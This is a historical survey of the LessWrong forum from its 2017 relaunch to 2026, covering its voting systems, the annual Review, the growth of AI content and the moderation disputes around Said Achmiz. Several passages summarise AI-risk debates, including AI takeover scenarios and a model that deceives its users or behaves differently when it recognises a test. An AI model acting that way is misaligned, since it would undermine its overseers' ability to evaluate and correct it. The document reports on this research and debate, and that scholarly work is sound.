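# LessWrong from its 2017 relaunch to 2026

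## The rebuild and the site's new customs, 2015–2021

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning, particularly why people hold false beliefs and how they might hold fewer. It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson started with others in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site and filled it with the daily essays that readers call the Sequences, which attracted a large community (Bloom, 2019, *A brief history of LessWrong*). Members publish posts, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma, which users also accumulate. The people and groups that formed around the site and its neighbouring blogs, online and in person, call themselves the rationality community. AI was a concern from the start, as Yudkowsky began teaching rationality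 because he wanted more people to be able to do AI safety research.

Activity peaked in 2011–13 and reached its low point in 2016–17, according to the site's wiki page *History of Less Wrong*. Many core members stopped posting around 2013, as the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area grew and they gave more time to other projects. These included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research nonprofit, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they didn't have to worry about whether a subject was allowed. The best known of these blogs was Scott Alexander's *Slate Star Codex*, begun in February 2013. Those who stayed had to deal with voting abuse. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* records that a user was banned in July 2014 for mass-downvoting particular people and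 apparently returned under another name in December, and that a second user was banned for retaliatory downvoting a year later. On 1 December 2016 Matthew Graves, a moderator who posts as Vaniver, disabled downvoting for everyone. Vaniver (2016), in *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, called this a stopgap until administrators could see who was voting on comments. Raising the karma needed to downvote, then only 10, would not have solved the problem, because the banned user might have had twenty accounts with enough karma to pass any reasonable threshold.

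### The case for one shared place

Four days before downvotes were disabled, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had argued for bringing the site back. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016) starts from the premise that humanity needs something like a miracle of good thought to survive, and that this small community has a real chance of helping. Salamon argues that such thought has to accumulate, which requires a single conversation where people have read the same things, share vocabulary, build on arguments that others already accept as probably valid, and have to answer when someone points out an error. By 2016 good writing still appeared, but it was spread across many blogs, and five rationalists in a room could no longer assume that everyone knew a given post.

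A reader who doubts the first premise can still accept most of the rest, which would apply to any group trying to make intellectual progress. Whether anyone could rebuild such a place was a harder question. Salamon's post drew 365 comments. An early commenter complained that nobody could tell who owned the old site or who was in charge, that it had lost Alexander because of its rule against politics, that the code was a mess, and that the name had lost its appeal. The commenter thought a community blog was bound to fail because strong writers like their independence, and wanted a page of links to other people's blogs under one clear leader. Salamon took up the suggestion of a single leader and nominated Graves as "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software. She offered to approach MIRI and Trike Apps, the company that ran the servers, about giving him the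 authority.

Graves was an unlikely candidate in that he had written in 2015 that the community should either repair LessWrong or close it to new posts, and he leaned towards closing it. Alexander was doubtful because he thought the revival projects were trying to break vicious circles, such as good writers staying away because others had, when the deeper problem was that only Yudkowsky had been able to make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like one subject. Without him, Alexander thought, readers found a bulletin board full of things that didn't interest them. Habryka, who would lead the rebuild, replied that any community with a steady flow of newcomers produces a lot of naive writing, as undergraduates do, and that the software should let newcomers write it without showing it to everyone.

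### The rebuild

In 2017, Oliver Habryka took the site on as a job. In Vaniver's *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), Graves admits that he had lacked some of the core skills and had never made the project his top priority. He talked to Habryka early that year, and Habryka joined and then did most of the work. Ben Pace soon became Habryka's full-time partner in running the site. Raymond Arnold did web development part-time, Eric Rogstad helped with the architecture, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the karma system. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports people trying to do the most good they can with their money and careers, gave $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000. Legally, the project was part of CFAR.

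The team threw out the old software, a copy of Reddit's code from around 2009. The discussion under *Downvotes temporarily disabled* suggests why. One volunteer describes spending several hours of a weekend trying to store a single number for a user, the simplest task he could think of, without working out how all the pieces connected. Another remarks that nobody with a stake in the site had direct access to its database. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (Habryka, 2017), the plan the team published in June, promised a modular codebase on modern web tools that outsiders could work on. It also tried to accommodate the independent bloggers. A writer could keep a separate blog and have each new post copied automatically to LessWrong, and trusted authors would be able to moderate discussion under their own posts. The plan still discouraged politics, and it added a guideline that a post should explain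 something to its readers rather than rally them to a cause.

A closed beta ran through the summer at lesserwrong.com, on a copy of the old site's database that included its posts and comments. The team opened the beta to everyone on 20 September 2017. Graves had promised that at the end of the beta, users who had more than 1,000 karma when he announced the vote could decide whether the new site should take over the main address. He wanted an "escape valve" in case the team had gone in the wrong direction. The beta lasted about six months, longer than the team had hoped. *Leaving beta*, the notice that opened the poll in March 2018, set the rule that a majority of votes against would stop the move.

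The *LW Migration Announcement* reports that of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 voted to archive, which is 87% in favour on a turnout of 31%. Voters could not choose to keep the old site as it was, because the team would probably have made it a read-only archive if the move had failed. The switch began on 22 March at 6pm Pacific time. Trike handed over a final snapshot of the database, and an hour later the main address began to point to the new server. Old links redirected to their new locations, and the team added users' old karma to what they had earned on the new site.

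CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* set out a plan to move the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site, onto LessWrong's codebase. In 2018 the LessWrong team also opened the Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum's wiki.

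Bloom, writing for the team in 2019, says that activity recovered from the slump and then held steady. The evidence for this is stronger for reading and voting than for commenting. *Data Analysis of LW*, a study by the team from spring 2019, found more new users viewing and voting each month than ever before, and about as many posting, but fewer commenting. Under *History of LessWrong*, a set of graphs from November 2018, one reader remarked that the relaunch had hardly changed the figures. A member of the team answered that the median number of comments per post had risen a little, but agreed that the overall effect on comments was relatively minor. One old user missed the days of hundreds of comments a day, and found it odd that posts on AI alignment now drew fewer replies than posts on decision theory once had. The relaunch looks weakest on this measure, and Salamon's argument had been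 about people answering one another.

### Votes that count for more

The June 2017 plan proposed "Eigenkarma", in which a vote's weight would depend on how many trustworthy users had upvoted the person casting it. The team built something simpler. A vote's weight depends on the voter's own karma, and since 2018 each user has had two kinds of vote: a normal one, which takes a click, and a strong one, which on a computer means holding the button down. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, the site's documentation, gives the thresholds, of which these are a selection:

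| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The scale is roughly logarithmic. Above 100 karma, a user's strong vote gains one point each time their karma roughly doubles. A veteran's normal vote counts for at most twice as much as a newcomer's, so most of the inequality comes from strong votes. If a user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes a comment, nine newcomers must upvote it to cancel the effect. Part of the Eigenkarma idea remains, because the votes that determine a user's karma are themselves weighted.

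The main argument for weighted voting is cultural. In the discussion attached to the documentation, one LessWrong user recalls that the team wanted to stop a surge of new users from swamping the site. Defenders compare it with Reddit, where the most upvoted post in a specialist group is often one that reached the site-wide front page and picked up votes from outsiders. They argue that weighted votes keep scores closer to the judgement of people who know the site. The team also wanted to discourage writers from seeking large audiences, which it thought would reward clickbait and tribal posts.

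However, the heaviest votes belong to people whose views existing voters already liked. *Revisiting the karma system*, a critique on the EA Forum of the same system, argues that it worsens groupthink by letting a fairly small number of people decide which threads get seen. The damage should be worst in comments, where few people vote and one or two strong votes stand out. Its author already had a strong vote worth 5 after writing fewer than a dozen top-level posts. LessWrong did not limit how often users could vote strongly, relying instead on good faith and the small nuisance of holding the button. Critics replied that this gave the least scrupulous users more influence, and that anyone who suspected others of overusing strong votes had a reason to do the same. Several high-karma users say they hardly use strong votes at all. These anecdotes suggest some restraint, but they also weaken the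 case for weighted voting, since the extra weight does little to protect the culture if conscientious veterans are embarrassed to use it.

### The Review

A post gets most of its votes in its first days, before anyone can know whether its ideas will hold up. Users published more than 2,000 posts in 2018, and no one could read them all. In late 2019 the team began the Review, a yearly process in which users reassess posts at least a year after publication. *The LessWrong 2018 Review* describes it as an experiment in the community's long-term feedback and rewards. Users nominated posts until 1 December, reviewed the nominees until the end of the month, and voted until 7 January. Authors could revise their posts in response to criticism. The team offered $2,000 in prizes for the top few posts and up to another $2,000 for the best reviews, and planned a printed book.

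For the final ballot the team used quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post takes more points than the last. The EA Forum later ran its own version. According to a comment under a post there by Lizka, one vote for a post took 1 point, four votes took 10, and nine took 45, out of a total of 500. These figures fit a rule in which the first vote takes 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so *n* votes take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points.

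Suppose a voter has 75 posts to judge, the number on the first LessWrong ballot. She gives nine votes to each of her 8 favourites (360 points), four to each of 10 good ones (100 points) and one to each of 40 she thinks worthwhile (40 points). That uses all 500 points and leaves 17 posts with no votes. If she put everything on a single post, she would get 31 votes for 496 points, compared with 152 votes on the spread-out ballot. A tenth vote for one of her favourites would take 10 points, enough to give a first vote to each of ten posts she had left out, so she should add it only if she cares about that favourite a great deal. If voters on the EA Forum overspend, the software shrinks all their votes in proportion.

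The effort required to vote was less predictable. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* reports that its author could fill in a ballot of 75 posts in about 20 minutes, while Arnold needed about two hours of heavy work and feared that most people would find the system too complicated. Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted (about 14%), and 39 users wrote a total of 120 reviews. *Embedded Agents*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, came first, ahead of Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. Both are about AI alignment.

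By the 2020 Review, which opened in December 2021, users were voting on a simpler seven-point scale, and the team was unsure whether to bring back the finer-grained quadratic voting for the final round. The discussion in *Do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase* centered on the purpose of the vote. Quadratic voting tempts people to give a mild downvote to everything they dislike, because the first vote on a post uses few points. One participant thought this was fine if the aim was to find posts that many people weakly agree on, but a fault if the aim was to reward posts that divide opinion. The team has continued to wait a year before reviewing posts, opening the Review of 2021's posts in December 2022 and the Review of 2022's in December 2023. The early rounds led to printed collections, beginning with *A Map That Reflects the Territory* and *The Engines of Cognition*.

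### Petrov Day and the pandemic

The site's best-known ritual falls on 26 September. On that date in 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. In 2019 the LessWrong team put a red button on the front page and sent codes to 125 users, any one of whom could take the page down for a day, but nobody did. The next year the team sent out 270 codes. An account posing as the administrators sent one user a message saying he had to enter his code to keep the site up. He entered it, and the front page went down. This was a poor result for a test of whether a few hundred people would resist the urge to destroy something, but it recreated Petrov's problem of deciding whether to believe a message better than the designers had planned.

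Members also point to COVID-19 as evidence that the site's habits of thought work. Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke*, posted on LessWrong at the end of February 2020, argued that people could see the danger but were waiting for social permission to act, and urged them to prepare. The World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and the British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, has since said that a LessWrong post affected the government's response.

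The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January, four weeks before Falkovich's post, so the post was behind the specialists, though ahead of Western governments and most of the public. Selection bias is a more serious problem. LessWrong carries thousands of posts a year, many of them about possible catastrophes, and people remember the warning that came true. Crediting the site's methods would require a count of its alarms from the same years, including those that came to nothing, and a comparison with other well-read groups that were following the news from Wuhan. Cummings's remark is evidence that by 2020 a post on the forum could reach people in power, but not that the site's methods worked.

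## How AI became the main subject, 2018–2026

In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum, which replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small site that MIRI ran for mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. The new forum covered all kinds of alignment research. Anyone can read it, but only members approved by the administrators can post there directly. Members' posts also appear on LessWrong. Posts and replies by non-members appear only on LessWrong unless a member or moderator promotes them to the Alignment Forum.

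Raymond Arnold, in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), describes the forum as a selection of especially good work that researchers can link to professionally without having to explain the odd topics elsewhere on LessWrong. It opened with three series of explanatory posts, including *Embedded Agency*, whose first part later won the 2018 Review, and a series on value learning by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In 2020 Shah judged that the forum had raised the field's teaching material from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. The score is rough, and Shah had written some of the material, but it suggests how little a newcomer could have learned from before 2018.

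When AI posts crowded LessWrong's front page in 2022, several people asked why the team didn't move them all to the Alignment Forum. Arnold answered that the Forum would then hold every AI post instead of a selection, and that LessWrong's users would still be thinking mostly about AI. He also thought AI and rationality belonged together, since one way to study rationality is to ask how you would build a perfectly rational mind from scratch.

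### The argument about doom

In November 2021, MIRI began publishing long conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who thought he was too pessimistic. Richard Ngo pressed him on why he thought alignment would be so hard. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, argued with him about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be.

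Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he had defined in 2018 as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only a modest effect on the economy until someone built a system able to overpower everyone.

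The two men looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano did, the result is weak evidence for his view of the speed of progress, but it is little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

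On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and should aim to fail with more dignity, measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about eighteen times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The measure gives people who think survival is very unlikely a reason to keep doing careful work. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers argued about how much of it was a joke.

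*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* followed in June, with 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would kill everyone. Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI systems might well permanently take power from humanity, and that researchers were neglecting the hardest parts of the problem. But he objected that Yudkowsky kept conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right the first time an AI is strong enough to take over, and that they can learn nothing useful before then.

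Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether humanity would get useful practice on weaker AI systems. Christiano expected years in which weaker systems would fail visibly, researchers would learn from the failures, and AI would help with the research. Yudkowsky expected methods that work on weak systems to fail on strong ones, when it would be too late to try again. The disagreement is hard to settle by observing current models. If researchers fix a model that deceives its users, Christiano can count that as practice, while Yudkowsky can answer that a model clever enough to recognize the test would have behaved differently.

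### The surge of 2022

LessWrong had an earlier surge of posts about COVID-19. By mid-March 2020 they made up half of all new posts, and the team rushed out the site's first tag to help readers manage them, as it explained in *[Site Meta] Feature Update*. It then extended tagging to every subject. Moderators apply six broad core tags, which now cover almost every post: Rationality, AI, World Modeling (how parts of the world work), World Optimization (how to improve it), Practical and Community.

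Arnold used these tags to count posts by subject. In 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, while the numbers for most other subjects held steady. At least at first, AI posts added to the other subjects rather than replacing them, but because the front page has limited room, readers often saw almost nothing but AI there. Arnold's graph left out posts with negative karma, and he noted that a stricter cutoff made AI's share even higher.

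ChatGPT did not cause the jump, because OpenAI released it nearly eight months later, on 30 November 2022. Arnold's explanation was that "Death With Dignity" and later "AGI Ruin" had shaken people at the same time as two striking systems appeared, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Programmes that trained new alignment researchers, such as SERI MATS and Refine, were also producing their first full-time workers. "AGI Ruin" came out in June, so it may have prolonged the surge but could not have started it. "Death With Dignity" and the two AI systems all appeared in the first week of April, so monthly counts cannot separate their effects.

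Arnold was not sure that any of this was bad, since he thought AI was the most urgent problem in the world. But he worried that people with other things to contribute might see a page full of AI and leave. He also worried about the site's habits of thought, which he believed AI research needed because so much of it deals with confused philosophical questions that nobody yet knows how to answer.

The second worry drew sharper disagreement. One reader argued that the Sequences wrongly picture the brain as a bundle of specialised, evolved parts, whereas the success of deep learning suggests that simple, general learning rules produce most of its abilities. Another accused him of attacking Yudkowsky's influences without identifying a passage that was wrong. A third, who worked on AI risk and had read little of the Sequences, thought it harmful to tell every alignment researcher to read them.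 None of them had more than anecdotes about whether reading the Sequences makes anyone better at alignment, and one participant suggested a survey.

The replies to the first worry are better evidence, because people were describing their own behaviour. One reader said there was too much AI to read, so he read almost none and visited less. He added that alignment posts seldom cited earlier work, so he couldn't tell new ideas from reinventions. Another, who lived in a rural area and had no technical training, found the posts so frightening that he had considered blocking the site. A reader who had been on LessWrong since the beginning came almost entirely for the AI and preferred its discussions to Reddit's. Several people wanted separate subforums. Others thought the site was good because it mixed subjects, and that readers would happily sort themselves into niches but lose something by doing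 so.

The team kept a single site and changed what people saw on it. It made a short selection from the Sequences for newcomers who would not read all 400 or so posts, and commissioned Duncan Sabien to turn CFAR's handbook into a series. It also filled the archive recommendations with posts on rationality and world modelling. In January 2023 it began promoting those two subjects by default in the main list of posts. The list's filter adds or subtracts a fixed number of points from a post's karma when the site ranks it. If a reader sets Rationality to +25 and AI to −25, the site ranks a rationality post with 20 karma as if it had 45, and an AI post with 60 as if it had 35.

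The filters missed some posts because new ones could appear before a moderator had tagged them. One reader who had hidden AI altogether kept finding AI posts, tagging them herself and refreshing the page. Many users didn't know that the filters existed. When the team asked for feedback in December 2023, some people said that hiding AI had solved the problem, but others described problems that filters couldn't fix. A software developer who had been reading for years said he could no longer recommend the site in good faith, because he couldn't tell whether the technical AI posts were right and suspected that some of the people upvoting them couldn't either.

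### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought many new users in 2023, and researchers later tried to measure whether the discussion of AI risk had changed too. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, and had 884 after cleaning the data. After reading a small sample closely, they distinguished "abstract" posts, about future systems that pursue goals of their own, from "tangible" posts, about harm from existing systems, usually because people misused them.

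To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a small language model to turn every sentence and post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to measure how similar each post was to each example. A post's score for a category was 70% its similarity to the nearest example and 30% its average similarity to all 32, and the researchers assigned each post to the category with the higher score. Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand and discussed them until they agreed. The program matched their final classifications 85% of the time, slightly more often than any two of the people had agreed before the discussion (80%).

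The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, though abstract risk remained the larger subject. The share still rose when the researchers excluded the posts that were hardest for the program to classify, and a smaller shift followed GPT-4. Most authors had written posts of both kinds, so the change doesn't look like one group of writers replacing another.

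It is less certain how much of this reflected a change in concern. One of the tangible examples was a sentence about jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules). No post could have mentioned ChatGPT before it existed, so some posts may have moved towards the tangible category only because their authors had a new name to use. The test of accuracy was also small, and 34 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 93%. Because the researchers looked only at posts already tagged as AI, their percentages don't measure how much of LessWrong was about AI. The surge of April 2022 falls inside their "before" year, so their result doesn't show it.

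### What the forum added to three debates

On 29 March 2023 *TIME* published an essay by Yudkowsky. A week earlier an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which states would enforce by bombing rogue data centres if necessary. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He posted the full text on LessWrong with an addendum. It defended saying openly that laws and treaties rest on force, and distinguished a treaty enforced by states from violence by individuals. The magazine version had not spelled out this distinction, and most people alarmed by the essay would never have seen the addendum.

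*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, appeared in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research within about two years, with human extinction as one of two endings. Lightcone built its website, which drew more than nine million views. LessWrong's archive of the year's top posts lists the scenario with 676 points and 222 comments. In June a physicist who writes as titotal posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after working through the calculations and code behind the scenario's dates.

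Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes five months, the first ten doublings take about 33 months, the next ten take 11, and the infinitely many that remain take 6. The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in 50 months wherever it starts, so the present ability of AI has little influence on the date. titotal argued that the modellers had not sufficiently justified such a drastic assumption, and that the curve fitted the past badly.

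The modellers had a reason for the curve's shape. An AI that can manage a project for a year may need few new skills to manage one for two, whereas going from an hour to two hours may need many. This makes some speeding up plausible, but it doesn't establish that the figure is 10% or that it stays constant. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied at length and accepted some of the criticisms. The team posted a new model on 31 December. titotal had objected to the original model's reasoning, and that objection doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives.

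The critique, a 39-minute read about modelling errors, scored 372 points, which was high for a post of that kind. Habryka, whose team had built the scenario's website, also thought its timelines were too short. The forum's users were evidently willing to upvote an attack on a work that many of them admired, but the critique reached only a tiny fraction of the scenario's audience.

In February 2026 a similar argument broke out over a paper known as "Hot Mess" from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. "Hot Mess" asked whether capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into bias, the mistake a model makes every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They called variance's share of the total "incoherence" and found that it grew as models spent longer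 reasoning. RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, replied with a post, saying in its title that the paper was overstated and the accompanying blog post was worse. The reply had 288 points by late May, according to LessWrong's list for 2026.

Incoherence can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose a small model makes 60 units of error from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger one makes 5 from bias and 10 from variance. Incoherence is 40% for the small model and 67% for the larger one, yet the larger model makes less error of both kinds. A growing share of random error therefore doesn't show by itself that capable systems will lack consistent goals, which an answer to "AGI Ruin" would need to show. The forum contributed a quick public challenge, from someone with no part in the work, to how a leading AI company had presented its own findings.

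### How much of the site is about AI

The closest available figure to a current one comes from LessWrong's tag index, which in August 2026 listed 20,017 posts under AI, or 44% of the 45,721 labels across the six core tags. World Modeling was next with 8,043, and Rationality had 5,966. A post can have more than one of these labels, but LessWrong's *The Core Tags* explains that the six categories are meant to overlap in only a small percentage of cases. The counts cover the site's whole history. AI made up no more than 30% of posts in 2021, so its share in the years since must be well above 44%, unless it was much more common in the site's early days.

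The table gives a rougher but more recent picture by counting posts whose titles mention AI, an AI model, an AI company or alignment.

| Sample of 50 posts | Titles about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest karma, 2025 | 24 | 48% |
| Highest karma, 2026 up to 26 May | 17 | 34% |
| All posts, 29–31 December 2025 | about 11 | 22% |

The last row comes from LessWrong's daily archive and covers part of a holiday week, when people post reviews of their year. All three figures are too low, because many titles don't show what the post is about. The rule misses Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which had the second-highest score of early 2026, and the announcement of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

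Reading the posts would help, but people disagree about those categories too. In one exchange about whether LessWrong neglected AI policy, a user sorted a batch of AI posts and judged 34% clearly relevant to policy. The person he was answering looked at the titles in the same batch and put the figure at 12–15%.

The fall from 24 titles to 17 is weak evidence that interest in AI has declined, because the 2026 list covers less than five months and karma measures what readers liked rather than what people wrote. The list does show that posts on other subjects can still attract a large audience on the site. Malmesbury's *My journey to the microwave alternate timeline* was the highest-scoring post of 2026 by late May, with 774 points.

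## Moderation, bans and machine-written text, 2018–2026

Salamon had argued in 2016 for a place where people point out each other's errors and get an answer. Such a place also needs writers, who may leave if every post draws hostile comments. In early 2018 the team let established authors moderate the comments on their own posts, including by setting rules for a thread and blocking particular users from it, as announced in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). According to Zack M. Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), authors needed 50 karma to do this on their personal blog posts and 2,000 on posts that moderators had placed on the front page.

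Arnold defended letting authors ban users from their own posts in comments reprinted in Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). He argued that some users are unbearable to a few authors but no trouble to anyone else, so a site-wide ban would be excessive. He also thought authors didn't owe critics space under their posts, since critics could publish replies elsewhere on the site.

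However, a reply elsewhere will probably reach fewer of the original's readers. Readers who see no objections under a post also can't easily tell whether nobody objected or the author had blocked the people who would have. Arnold worried most about posts that propose rules for everyone. When Duncan Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of norms for conversation on the site, he was blocking Davis, who disagreed with him about such norms. Arnold wanted software that would let anyone comment on posts like this.

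### New users and new kinds of vote

In spring 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in newcomers, the moderators raised their standards. They reviewed people's first posts and comments before publication and listed the ones they rejected on a public page. They also introduced automatic limits on how often someone could post or comment if their recent writing had attracted too many downvotes.

A rate limit is milder than a ban and takes little of a moderator's time, but it doesn't show the user what to do differently. One restricted user complained that nobody had explained his limit, and suspected that a single opponent's downvotes had caused it. The moderators then produced messages in which they had told him, only in general terms, that the limit was his warning and that most people weren't finding his comments helpful enough. The team thought it owed explanations to established users but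 mostly not to new ones. That saves time, but new users, who know the least about the site's customs, have to work out their mistakes from a score.

Such a score is especially hard to interpret if a downvote can mean either "this is badly argued" or "I disagree". In 2022 the team had separated the two by giving comments a second vote, for agreement. If a comment has 25 karma and −12 agreement, readers were glad to see it but thought it was wrong. Only the first score counts towards the author's karma, so an unpopular opinion needn't lower it, provided voters keep the two questions apart. In 2023 the team added reactions, small labels that readers can attach to a comment, and dialogues, in which people write a post together as a conversation.

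### Sabien and Achmiz

Said Achmiz had been commenting since 2010. He built readthesequences.com, an edition of Yudkowsky's essays, and is a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. He often asked authors for an example or a definition, and he kept asking if the answer didn't satisfy him. In 2018 Ben Pace gave him an official warning for demanding that other people put more effort into explaining than he did in return. A second warning would have brought a month's suspension. By Arnold's account, Achmiz declined to change his style but offered to stop commenting in certain ways if the moderators gave him specific rules.

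Sabien, who had written many of the site's most highly rated posts, wanted much stricter moderation. He thought misrepresentations did lasting damage if they stood for long, and wanted moderators to correct them within about a day. Arnold agreed that they did harm, but he didn't think correcting them should be the moderators' top priority.

Sabien and Achmiz clashed across several threads in spring 2023, while the team was considering norms based on a post by Sabien that Achmiz was blocked from commenting on. In *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, Arnold (2023) wrote that the two were probably among the five most complained-about users since the relaunch. He thought both followed the rules, but that each was working hard to be a good member of a kind of community the team wasn't trying to build. He allowed each of them two more comments and then suspended both. To return, they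 would have to commit to changing their behaviour, accept a technical limit, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

Sabien expected to be fine with most versions of these terms. He said that asking for examples was a good habit, but he objected to someone who spent 85% or more of his comments asking other people to do work. As a test, he proposed that the team ask roughly ten valued writers who had left whether stricter moderation would have suited them. He predicted it would have, and promised to take a contrary result seriously.

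Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous essayist, thought that asking for examples was one of the skills the site most lacked, and that an author who had none could say so. Arnold argued that people developing new reasoning techniques were already discussing them elsewhere, so the site was losing work it existed to support. Davis asked in reply why authors who didn't want to hear from Achmiz couldn't just block him. Another user thought that two conceptions of the site were in conflict, and that removing the most accomplished advocate of each would not resolve the conflict.

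Achmiz eventually received a limit of three comments per post per week, for three months. One critic of such limits said that her best discussions with friends ran to about thirty exchanges, so a cap would prevent the best threads as well as many bad ones.

### The 2025 ban

Habryka thought Achmiz's comments improved for a few months and then reverted. In 2025, after another long argument about authors' power to block people, he banned Achmiz from the site for three years. He estimated that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year since the relaunch trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

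In the typical thread Habryka describes, Achmiz asks a short question that readers could take as curiosity or as an accusation. The author answers at length, and Achmiz finds the answer inadequate. When someone asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz denies judging anyone. Habryka guesses that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that rate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of six posts creates a total of five hours of work for their authors.

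Authors could ignore the questions, but Habryka thought readers would take their silence as an admission. He quoted a 2020 comment in which Achmiz said that an author who left simple requests for clarification unanswered "should be interpreted as ignorant". Habryka also thought votes did little to correct this, because only moderators and a few very active users were still voting by the third level of a thread.

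He also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. Suppose an offence brings a gain of *b* and the offender gets caught with probability *p*. A penalty *c* will deter him only if

*p* × *c* > *b*.

Habryka thought that veiled hostility was hard to prove, so proven cases deserved heavy punishment. If moderators catch one offence in five, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter offenders. But this formula leaves out the risk of punishing the innocent. Veiled hostility looks like an honest question, which makes it hard to prove and also makes it easy for a moderator to mistake an honest question for hostility.

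Davis answered in May 2026 with a critique of about 18,000 words, arguing that the tools from 2018 were enough. Eight users had blocked Achmiz from their posts, and he had not tried to get round the blocks. Habryka complained that Achmiz punished authors for blocking him by criticising the practice and continuing the blocked conversations on his own page. Davis thought a reasonable person would want to do both, for example to explain why he had stopped replying.

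The karma thresholds weaken Davis's argument. Writers with fewer than 2,000 karma couldn't block anyone from their front-page posts, and newer writers are probably the most likely to leave after a discouraging thread. But the team could have lowered the threshold, which would have been a much smaller step than a ban.

Davis was more successful in challenging Habryka's factual claim that many top authors gave Achmiz as a leading reason for not posting. Habryka had earlier named Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the discouraged. Alexander told Davis he could recall no personal experience of Achmiz, though he deferred to Habryka about what the two of them might have discussed in 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had changed from negative to positive. Several other authors clearly disliked Achmiz's comments, but Sabien was the only prominent author Davis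 found who had unambiguously kept work off the site because of Achmiz.

Habryka said that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained. Davis replied that if the comments threatened the site, one should expect authors to complain. In 2023 Arnold did recall complaints from seven users outside the team, each with more than 2,000 karma, one of whom said they had left because of Achmiz. But he didn't name them, so nobody outside the team can check. The public case for the ban therefore depends heavily on Habryka's reading of the comments.

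Davis also objected that Habryka seldom asked whether the criticisms were correct, which Davis thought a moderator should do first. One thread Habryka cited was about a post on yeast, whose author said it equipped readers to make cider. Achmiz disputed this, citing instructions that warned that simple methods gave poor results. Habryka thought a critic could do harm even with fair points, if answering them used up the author's time and willingness to write. Davis thinks a forum for correcting errors gives up its purpose if it bans someone whose corrections are sound, while Habryka thinks the forum will run out of posts if it never bans such people.

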